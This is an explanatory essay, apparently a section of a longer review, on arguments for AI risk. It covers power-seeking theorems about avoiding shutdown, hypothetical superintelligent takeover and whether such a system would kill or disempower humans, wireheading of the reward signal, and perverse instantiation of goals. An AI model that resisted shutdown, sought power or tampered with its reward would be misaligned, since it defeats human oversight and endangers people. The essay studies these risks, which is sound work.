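Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets it whatever it does. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose one of three states and stay there has a POWER of 3/4, because the best of three random numbers is 3/4 on average.

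Suppose an agent can either shut itself down permanently or go through a door to three rooms and stay forever in whichever it likes. It cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the final state matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18, or three-quarters, the agent does best by going through the door.

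The proof takes any reward function that ranks shutdown highest and swaps shutdown's reward with room A's, which produces a new reward function under which the agent should go through the door. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has at least one partner that favours staying on, so at least half of reward functions favour staying on. That is all Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the guaranteed share to three-quarters for a small environment from the original paper. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" screen and surviving keeps thousands of outcomes open, perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

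The theorem covers finite environments in which the agent sees everything relevant and acts optimally. It also requires one set of options to contain a copy of the other, as the three rooms include a match for the single shutdown state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't see everything relevant in most real tasks and that trained systems rarely act optimally, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture, without proving it, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources, leaving less for other agents.

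Even in simple models, seeking power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner's post about the theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (MDP stands for Markov decision process), describes a small environment where the move that leaves no further choices is optimal for about 91% of reward functions drawn from one skewed distribution. The post also compares instrumental goals to driving to the airport, which is a good first step towards almost any distant destination unless the traveller owns a private jet that can leave from anywhere.

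In May 2023 Turner added a note to the post, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does. In reinforcement learning, reward changes a system during training, and the trained system need not aim to maximise reward. A theorem about the best way to collect reward may therefore be little help in predicting what the system will do. For this kind of reason, Turner and Tadepalli moved away from optimal policies and extended the result to a range of other ways of making decisions. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studied how the training process affects the incentives to seek power.

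### Useful, pursued and catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems would not establish the danger even if their assumptions held. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that the agents will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom uses the word "implying" in his definition to move from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, but the argument for catastrophe also needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

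Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money and influence, few would commit serious crimes for them, and hardly anyone seeks to control all of humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing, and not just because they expect to fail.

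The bank example depends on values that a robbery would violate, and an agent indifferent to people has no such values about them. A paperclip maximiser would refrain from the robbery only if it expected to end up with fewer paperclips as a result. An agent with a human-like mixture of values would therefore often reject useful actions that the agents in Bostrom's argument would rarely reject. Thorstad's objection then depends on whether developers will build agents of Bostrom's kind, and he doubts that flawed training objectives would produce anything so extreme.

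His criticism of the theorem is harder to answer. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save whales or help humanity would seek it too. The theorem also concerns shutdown, which an agent can avoid without disempowering everyone. To conclude that it would disempower people, one must also show that staying on requires control over them.

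Thorstad then supposes that designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine final states and the door still leads to three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. By the same counting, most agents would now go to Dreamland and stay there, which would give designers an easy safety measure. Objecting that a clever agent would see all nine states as much the same means rejecting the counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

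Thorstad also questions how much rearranging rewards can tell us about an actual agent. If an agent values shutdown at 3 and the three rooms at 2, 1 and 0, it will shut down. Eighteen of the 24 ways to assign those numbers would send it through the door instead, but it acts on the values it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he isn't lucky to have that preference just because the reverse is possible. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more possible bad preferences, but doesn't make him any more likely to harm her.

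Dreamland seriously undermines the idea that a share of reward functions is a probability. It is a much weaker objection to the paperclip example, which never relied on counting reward functions. A paperclip maximiser would stay out of Dreamland because it contains no paperclips. The paperclip argument needs an agent with a lasting goal in the outside world, whereas the theorem was supposed to work for almost any goal.

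### When is power-seeking predictable?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also examined convergence formally and found weak biases rather than strong convergence. According to Thorstad, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering people could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep options open is also different from a tendency to make them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that showing that agents will seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about their goals.

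In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis against Gallow and against Thorstad's earlier criticisms in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He drops the assumption that the agent collects reward step by step. His agent assigns a utility to each final outcome, and an observer has no idea which outcomes it prefers. He defines power as the range of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

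If one position offers every lottery over outcomes that another offers, plus some extra ones, an agent with unknown preferences is more likely to choose the position with the larger range. If that range extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little probability towards an outcome it likes better, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened after its destruction by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it.

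Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that these results are elementary, but thinks they still matter because they imply that an agent may give something up or take some risk to gain power. The results are hard to apply in practice because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others.

He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose. His proof compares two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving each of the others with probability 1/6. An easily pleased agent, which values one outcome at 0 and the others at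 1, has an expected value of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, which values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, has an expected value of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on which sort of agent occupies it.

The difficulty largely disappears when an agent can gain absolute power. Whatever an agent wants, it would do at least as well with the power to bring about any outcome with certainty as it would in any other position. Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking to be more predictable among agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, unless their prospects are already very good or trying would mean giving up a lot. Suppose a successful bid for power is worth almost 1 to an agent and a failed bid is worth 0. An agent that could otherwise expect 0.05 would try if its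 chance of success were above about 5%, while one that could otherwise expect 0.9 would want a chance above 90%.

Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful parties. This connects two seemingly separate premises of Bostrom's argument, because an indifferent system without a decisive lead would find it harder to take control and would also have less reason to try. Tarsney leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. Friends ordering a pizza could each have absolute power over the toppings if all of them were willing to give way, but agents that want different things and won't defer to one another cannot all have such power.

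### Machines with no will to dominate

Many AI researchers find the scenario implausible because they think machines have no desire to rule anyone. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, collects several versions of this objection. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects AI to remain a useful tool for centuries, because nobody will know how to make it human enough to be malevolent. The philosopher John Searle argues that a machine would need real malice before anyone had to fear it, and that real malice requires consciousness, which he thinks computers lack. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when the urge to dominate is a product of primate evolution. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and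 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in 2019, and Turner and colleagues cite them as holding that the worry may come from treating machines like people.

These objections are good ones against films about vengeful robots, but Bostrom and Russell do not assume that an AI would want revenge. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe trace the risk to powerful optimisation and say that it "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". Deep Blue, the IBM computer, beat Garry Kasparov at chess without any desire to humiliate him. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard while Deep Blue moves a robotic knight that could crush them. That person would care about which moves the machine was likely to make and would care little whether it was really playing chess in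 Searle's sense.

MIRI also mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. This shows that a program can do great damage without malice, but the program did not seek power or resist attempts to stop it. MIRI's comparison with invasive species fits the argument better, since a plant can drive its competitors to extinction by taking the light and water they need. But such a plant descends from a long line of successful competitors, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness to people, so a comparison with domesticated species is at least as natural.

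Pinker's better point is that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Bostrom agrees, since this is close to his own orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's argument applies only to systems that have both intelligence and a goal that reaches far into the future. A system without such a goal would have no reason to seek world domination, however intelligent it was.

### Systems that do not maximise anything

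A more serious objection is that real AI systems may not resemble the single-minded maximiser in the examples. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a bounded task. One service might translate documents and another design proteins, with no overall agent pursuing a long-term goal. A service that finishes its task and stops has little use for survival or resources beyond that task.

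One traditional reason for expecting highly capable agents to maximise expected utility is that agents that don't can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it owns A, a trader can offer it C for a penny, then B for another penny, then A for a third, leaving the agent where it started but three pence poorer. Some writers conclude that competition or training will remove such inconsistencies until highly capable agents behave like expected-utility maximisers. The philosopher Adam Bales has criticised this argument, and Tarsney is also sceptical of it, although he assumes a maximiser in his own proofs. Bostrom makes the related concession that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having inconsistent beliefs, and saves the effort of removing them.

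Commercial pressure may push developers towards agents anyway. Tarsney points out that systems that can carry out complex plans on their own could replace human labour, which makes them extremely valuable. Developers already build agents by connecting a language model to software that lets it plan towards a user's objective, act, and revise the plan when something goes wrong. A company that wants a system to run a year-long project will want it to keep pursuing the objective and deal with obstacles. Such a system falls well short of maximising anything, but it is more goal-directed than a service that translates one document and stops.

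An agent doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser to seek power. Many human politicians do so despite having inconsistent preferences. The argument requires an agent that pursues a long-term goal fairly steadily, gives people little weight, and has few other values to restrain it. The most extreme examples, such as an agent that turns the solar system into equipment for counting 32 paperclips, also require an agent that doesn't stop when its work is good enough.

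An agent might also dislike taking power in itself, even when power would help it achieve its goals, as an honest official refuses a bribe that would pay for something worthwhile. Tarsney suggests that observers who know nothing about an agent's basic preferences should consider this aversion no more likely than an attraction to power, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. But developers can try to train the aversion into a system, and whether they succeed will depend on their methods, not on how many possible agents lack it.

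## Would a system that did not care about people leave them alive?

Suppose an AI system has enough power to decide what happens to humanity, and its final goals don't include people's welfare. It might kill everyone, kill billions while some survive, or leave most people alive but with no say over their future, as humans have done with gorillas. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines an omnicidal event as one that kills all or almost all humans. Losing control to such a system doesn't by itself imply that it would kill anyone, so anyone who predicts extinction needs a further argument.

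### Death as a by-product

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives the usual argument. Plants, animals and people contain energy, and a system with no concern for them has reason to extract it whenever it would get out more than it put in. This holds even if there are richer sources elsewhere, because the system can use those as well. Soares recalls, from a calculation not rechecked in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. A system trying to expand quickly might use that energy for an early boost.

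The system could also kill people indirectly. If it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that when such systems use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

Soares adds that a superintelligence might kill people to stop them from building a rival. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival even if its makers were not. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this. He answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows with the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. He says the horses kept since then survive because some people like having them around.

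If this argument is right, it implies human extinction, since nobody would survive the loss of the Sun. But it applies only to a system that is completely indifferent to people and can always use more resources. Soares accepts that predicting human extinction also requires showing that AI is unlikely to care about people at all, which his post doesn't attempt.

### What it would cost to spare people

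Some enthusiasts for faster AI development argue that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth's share of sunlight is certainly tiny. The Sun shines evenly in all directions, so at the Earth's distance d its light is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². With R at 6,370 km and d at 150 million km, the share is

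πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,370 / 300,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A system that left a gap for the Earth while collecting the rest of the Sun's light would therefore give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. The energy in the biosphere equals about ten days of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which the whole Sun gives out in about 0.0004 seconds, so burning the biosphere would be attractive only to a system that hadn't yet built its collectors.

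The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying under Soares's post, thought that sparing people would set the system back more through delay than through lost sunlight. In his view, industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and this is a more plausible cause of mass death than a Dyson sphere. Keeping the Earth liveable might delay the system by about a month. He guessed that killing people would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A very powerful system could also use less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against human rivals, though a weaker one might find killing people easier.

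If sparing people takes so few resources, even a very slight concern for them might save them. If a system valued humanity's survival at a millionth of everything else it could obtain, and sparing people used up a billionth, it would gain a thousand times what it gave up. Christiano estimates a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and thinks most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects AI systems' preferences to form messily, as human ones do, and sees no good reason to be confident that they would include no concern for people. He acknowledges that a slight dislike of people could be just as decisive. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, mostly because of conflict and preferences other than simply wanting resources.

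Soares and Christiano disagree mainly about how likely complete indifference is. A system that gives people no weight and one that gives them almost none would make the same choice in nearly every situation. They could differ on whether to spare people, because doing so would take so few resources.

### A low price and a reason to pay it

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. Earth's share of the Sun's output corresponds to about $77 of Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Even if he spent his whole fortune $77 at a time on things picked at random, he could make only about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more possible things to buy.

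The size of the solar system therefore gives little support to the optimist's case. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth. A system could keep people alive without a large solar system, but it would have no reason to leave the gap that lets sunlight reach the Earth unless it wanted them alive.

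This refutes the argument from size, but not Christiano's argument, which relies on the system having some concern for people. Yudkowsky also has to assume that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. His simplest reason is that if OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. This is a reason to expect ambitious systems, but a company can want a system that works hard on its assignments without wanting one that encloses the Sun.

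Soares replied to Christiano that an AI with slight concern for people might preserve the wrong thing. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but expects it to build an improved imitation of them. He and Yudkowsky develop the point in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that wanted to preserve people might still change them, just as people who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. Or it might care about "people" but count nearly all animals among them, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous.

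Several of their other examples leave humans alive. In one, the AI holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. In another, it builds people a small habitable world and satisfies their wishes for spite and vengeance along with their nobler ones. These futures would be terrible, but they involve loss of control rather than immediate extinction. *IABIED Misc Discussion Thread* quotes a passage of the book predicting that most powerful AIs built by anything like current methods "would not choose to build a future full of happy, free people". This prediction doesn't imply extinction either, because a system could choose not to build that future and still let people live.

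The post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about what slight concern for people would achieve. It argues that if a superintelligence decided to keep humanity's future going, it could do so as well as the resources it chose to commit would allow. That seems right about the system's ability, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would want to do this well by human standards.

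### Putting numbers on it

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He assumes that the AIs have already seized effectively all power and did not get it through deals that they then honour. In that case, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about 50% of people to die, averaged over scenarios that range from almost nobody dying to everyone dying.

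Greenblatt agrees with Soares that if the AIs had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably through industrial expansion. But he thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive. Training might make them care slightly about people, or they might expect another party, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for sparing people. He sees about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, be in an industrial race with one another, or never get around to such a minor priority. That leaves roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.80) that a small motive exists and is enough.

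After some adjustments, including a 30% chance that the AIs care a good deal more than slightly, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion. If that doesn't happen, he sees a further 5% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone, since killing people may make it easier to gain or keep power. An active wish to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them, adds about 4%. In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, which gives the overall figure:

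0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Nearly everything depends on his 85% estimate that the AI would care about people at least slightly, for which he gives reasons but no data. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument could not put that chance above 10–15%, which would lower the 70% to about 10% and make extinction the likely result.

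His estimates also average over systems with different degrees of concern for people, so they don't describe a completely indifferent one. Most of the estimated chance that people survive comes from systems with some concern for them.

### Would people be worth keeping for what they produce?

A system that did not care about people might still keep them alive for what they produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) models a superintelligence that gives human welfare zero weight and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. If people can credibly threaten to punish theft, it buys the zinc. If it is too strong for people to punish, but they could flee to its rivals, it may take only part of their output so that they stay.

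In a harder case, a single superintelligence rules everyone and nobody can leave. It can seize everything now, worth S, and get only s in each later period because people have lost their means or their incentive to produce. Or it can take a smaller amount T in every period, as a tax. If δ is the value today of one unit received next period, taxing is at least as good as seizing when

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

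With S = 100, T = 20 and s = 5, the system taxes people if δ is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough for this. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, as some researchers propose for safety, could therefore make a powerful one more destructive.

Thompson also considers a system that gets only one chance to take anything. People could then produce no more than they need to live on, which would leave little worth stealing, and a sufficiently patient system would do better to pay them in advance to make zinc. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the system is impatient.

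Thompson's model is an argument that a superintelligence would not drive people extinct, but it gives little reason to expect them to stay in control. He says the same reasoning applies to a superintelligence that enslaves people, which would feed and educate them if that increased what it could extract from them.

The system in the model cannot replace people with machines. If machines on the same land would produce 50 per period, the system would do better to remove the people than to tax them for 20. Patience would then make the system more dangerous to people, because a patient system has more reason to invest in building the machines. Thompson discusses a superintelligence that needs nothing people make, and suggests that people could bribe it to limit the damage it does. But they would need to offer something that it wanted and could not take.

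Thompson appeals to comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would value human output. This is the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia then works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

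Freedonia saves an hour by trading, but it might gain far more by taking Sylvania's land and filling it with its own bakeries. Ricardo's principle compares trade with no trade, and assumes that both countries survive and keep their land and workers. It doesn't show that people would produce more of what a superintelligence wants than machines could from the same sunlight and land. Soares similarly argues that a capable enough system could rearrange atoms into a better trading partner.

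*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that, even without violence, comparative advantage guarantees people a useful task but not a wage they can live on. If a day's food costs $5 because machines bid up the price of land, a worker whose best task earns $2 a day will starve. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that, unlike horses, people can use new technology, own capital (including the AIs), and spend the proceeds on one another's work.

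That answer is reasonable for an economy in which people's property rights hold. In a law review article, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs rights to make contracts and own property too, because they think current law gives humans and AIs reason to destroy or permanently disempower each other. Such rights could make peaceful trade more attractive as long as each side has something to offer and courts can enforce the bargain. The rights would not restrain a system that could ignore the courts and no longer needed human workers.

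## Why is it hard to give a machine the goals we intend?

Russell and Bostrom both think that giving a machine exactly the goals its makers intend is much harder than it sounds. The makers have to state the right goal and make sure that the trained machine pursues it. If they could do both, nobody would have to bargain with a superintelligence or hope that it cared slightly about people.

### The standard model and what it leaves out

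Russell traces the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it, to an old idea about human intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he quotes Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take their ends as given. Later thinkers added probability and utility to this account, and early AI researchers adopted it as their definition of an intelligent machine.

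Russell thinks this definition suits people because they are entitled to pursue their own objectives. A machine should pursue the objectives of the people it works for, but under the standard model it will do so only if they manage to include everything they care about in the objective they give it.

Russell gives an example in a passage of *Human Compatible* that Thorstad quotes. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the whole medical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because the fastest way to find a cure is to run trials on everyone. The request specified only speed and a cure, so the system gives no weight to consent, pain or the number of people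 it makes ill.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) explained in mathematical terms why "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

If a machine's objective leaves something out, that thing is at risk when changing it helps with something the objective counts. Suppose a delivery firm tells a scheduling program to minimise delivery times. The objective leaves out the drivers' rest, but less rest means faster deliveries, so the objective favours cutting rest until the program hits some limit, such as the law or drivers falling asleep at the wheel. The colour of the vans is also left out, but it isn't at risk in the same way because repainting them wouldn't speed up deliveries.

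*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that Russell's claim is not obviously true. The claim probably holds when the objective pushes some quantity far outside its normal range. It may fail when the quantity only has to reach an ordinary value. For example, a firm content with last year's delivery times could leave its drivers' hours unchanged.

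The firm could also add rest to the objective, and then whatever else it discovers it has forgotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, doubt that anyone can finish such a list. They compare an objective to a contract. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that contracts are incomplete, usually because a complete one would be impossible or too costly to write. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate later or let a judge supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that perfect specification is routinely impossible for AI systems too, and that researchers should design them on the assumption that their objectives will always be incomplete.

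Gaps in human contracts are usually tolerable because people have reasons outside the contract to avoid causing harm. A builder's contract does not forbid him to burn down the house next door to improve the view, but he has his own reasons not to, and he would go to prison if he did. A machine that optimises only its stated objective has no reasons of its own to avoid harms that the objective leaves out.

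### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. The machine satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that horrifies the people who chose it. The philosopher John Danaher works through Bostrom's examples in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers tell a superintelligence to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. Instead, it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin, because that takes less effort. If the programmers had forbidden it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy, it could put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

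Danaher explains that people have innate and learned filters that keep such methods from occurring to them. Programmers therefore don't think to rule these methods out, and a machine without the same filters may treat them as reasonable options.

Some goals are easy to state exactly but still produce behaviour nobody intended. For example, a programmer can tell a machine to maximise its future reward signal. A capable machine might then seize control of the circuit that produces the signal and hold the signal at its maximum, which researchers call wireheading. Bostrom expects such a machine to continue gathering resources even then, to keep the signal high for as long as possible.

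*Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares two ways a satellite navigation device can fail. A miswired device will probably not work at all, but one given the wrong address will guide the car quite efficiently to the wrong place. A perverse instantiation is like the wrong address, since it requires a machine in which nearly everything else works.

Bostrom can answer each proposed safeguard with a stranger scenario, and Danaher is unsure how far-fetched a scenario must be before people may ignore it. A method that sounds absurd today might become likely once a machine is capable enough. Examples can't settle this question, which is one reason to look for a general result.

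### When better optimisation makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's claim about omitted variables. In their model, the world has L attributes, all of which people value. True utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources make it impossible to raise all of them forever. Each attribute also has a minimum value. People give a machine a proxy objective that counts only J of the attributes (J < L), and the machine improves the proxy as far as it can.

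If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could still improve its proxy score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, so it would not have settled there.

Suppose, for example, that people's true utility is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, and that resources limit x + y to 10. The machine's proxy for utility is x alone. It starts from x = y = 2 and raises x, leaving y untouched until the resources run out.

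| x (in the proxy) | y (left out) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.58 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

People gain at first because the machine uses spare resources. These run out at x = 8, and any further gain in x must come from y. An extra unit of x is then worth about 1/8 to people, while a unit of y is worth about 1/2, so each exchange makes them worse off. The proxy keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only x, or who stopped checking people's welfare at x = 8, would think the machine was a success. The best possible result, 3.22, comes from x = y = 5, which the machine never reaches on this path.

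The main theorem extends this to any incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it counts. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or below it if the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The floor on y matters a great deal. If y couldn't fall below 1, the machine would stop at x = 9 with a utility of 2.20, and people would still be better off than at the start. The theorem also requires that the achievable states above any given level of utility form a compact set, which here means one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This fails if true utility is x + y, because utility would stay at 10 however much y the machine swapped for x. The condition often holds when each further unit of something matters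 less to people, which is true of most things they want.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy counts only the first two. Overall utility rises, levels off and then drops, and the same thing happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes. The functions are made up, so the example illustrates the theorem but is not evidence about any real website.

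Yudkowsky thinks small errors in a goal are enough to ruin everything. In a passage Danaher quotes, he compares a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits right. Dialing that number doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the intended person. A species that shared nearly all human values but got bored much less easily might spend most of its computing power replaying one perfect experience.

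The logarithm example only partly supports him. If the proxy is 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y, which gives y far too little weight, the machine will stop at x = 9 and y = 1. True utility is then 2.20, which is still better than at the starting point. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, the machine continues to x = 9.99, where true utility is −2.30. People lose something from a moderate error in the weights, but they can lose nearly everything if the proxy gives almost no weight to something vital. Thorstad similarly remarks that a machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned without being dangerous.

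Keeping the omitted attributes fixed would prevent the loss. In the example, a machine that could not change y would stop at x = 8, where people do well. But designers would have to protect a large set of things they had failed to list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. They also show that people can keep gaining by revising the proxy as they go, provided the machine wastes no resources, does not change the world faster than people can react, and does not hinder the revisions.

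### How much would people have to tell it?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe objective would have to contain. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score an agent only by the outcome. These are attractive because a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. An objective that scores each action, for example by comparing it with what a person would do, gives up that advantage.

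Their argument depends on the difference between not knowing how to act and not knowing what to aim for. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, useless and harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network would behave very differently. The network would assign arbitrary scores to what the robot's cameras see, and the robot would try to rearrange the world into whatever pattern scored highest, which might not include people. Neither network has learned what people want, but the second robot is dangerous because it is competent.

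Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold V, which lies somewhere between the values these two robots would achieve. The threshold can be quite close to the value of simply leaving things as they are, so a catastrophe in this sense need not mean extinction. Their theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about people's true preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

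bits ≥ (1 / p) × [V log₂(V / b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) / (1 − b))].

Here b is a baseline, roughly the value a capable agent achieves by maximising an objective chosen in ignorance. The expression in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL factor, which measures how far apart V and b are. It grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome.

The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. Dividing by p matters because the designer chooses the objective before anyone knows which outcomes are achievable. If each safe outcome has a one in a million chance of being achievable, the designer needs to list about a million to have a reasonable hope that one is achievable.

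With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the KL factor is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits.

The minimum is 2.33 million bits (about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many phone photos) if p is one in a million, and about 290 gigabytes if p is one in a trillion. Changing the baseline matters much less, since a baseline of 0.0001 would raise the KL factor only to 5.64 bits. Nobody has measured p, and until someone estimates it, the theorem is of little use for judging how hard the task is.

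Marklund and colleagues believe the true requirement is prohibitive. They consider a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and test results. Describing one such outcome might take terabytes, and a plan for every contingency might need millions or billions of them. But they offer these figures as an illustration. A language model also learns from terabytes of text, some of it about what people want, so even 290 gigabytes is not obviously out of reach. (Nor would a small minimum show that a small objective is safe, because the theorem gives a necessary amount and not a sufficient one.)

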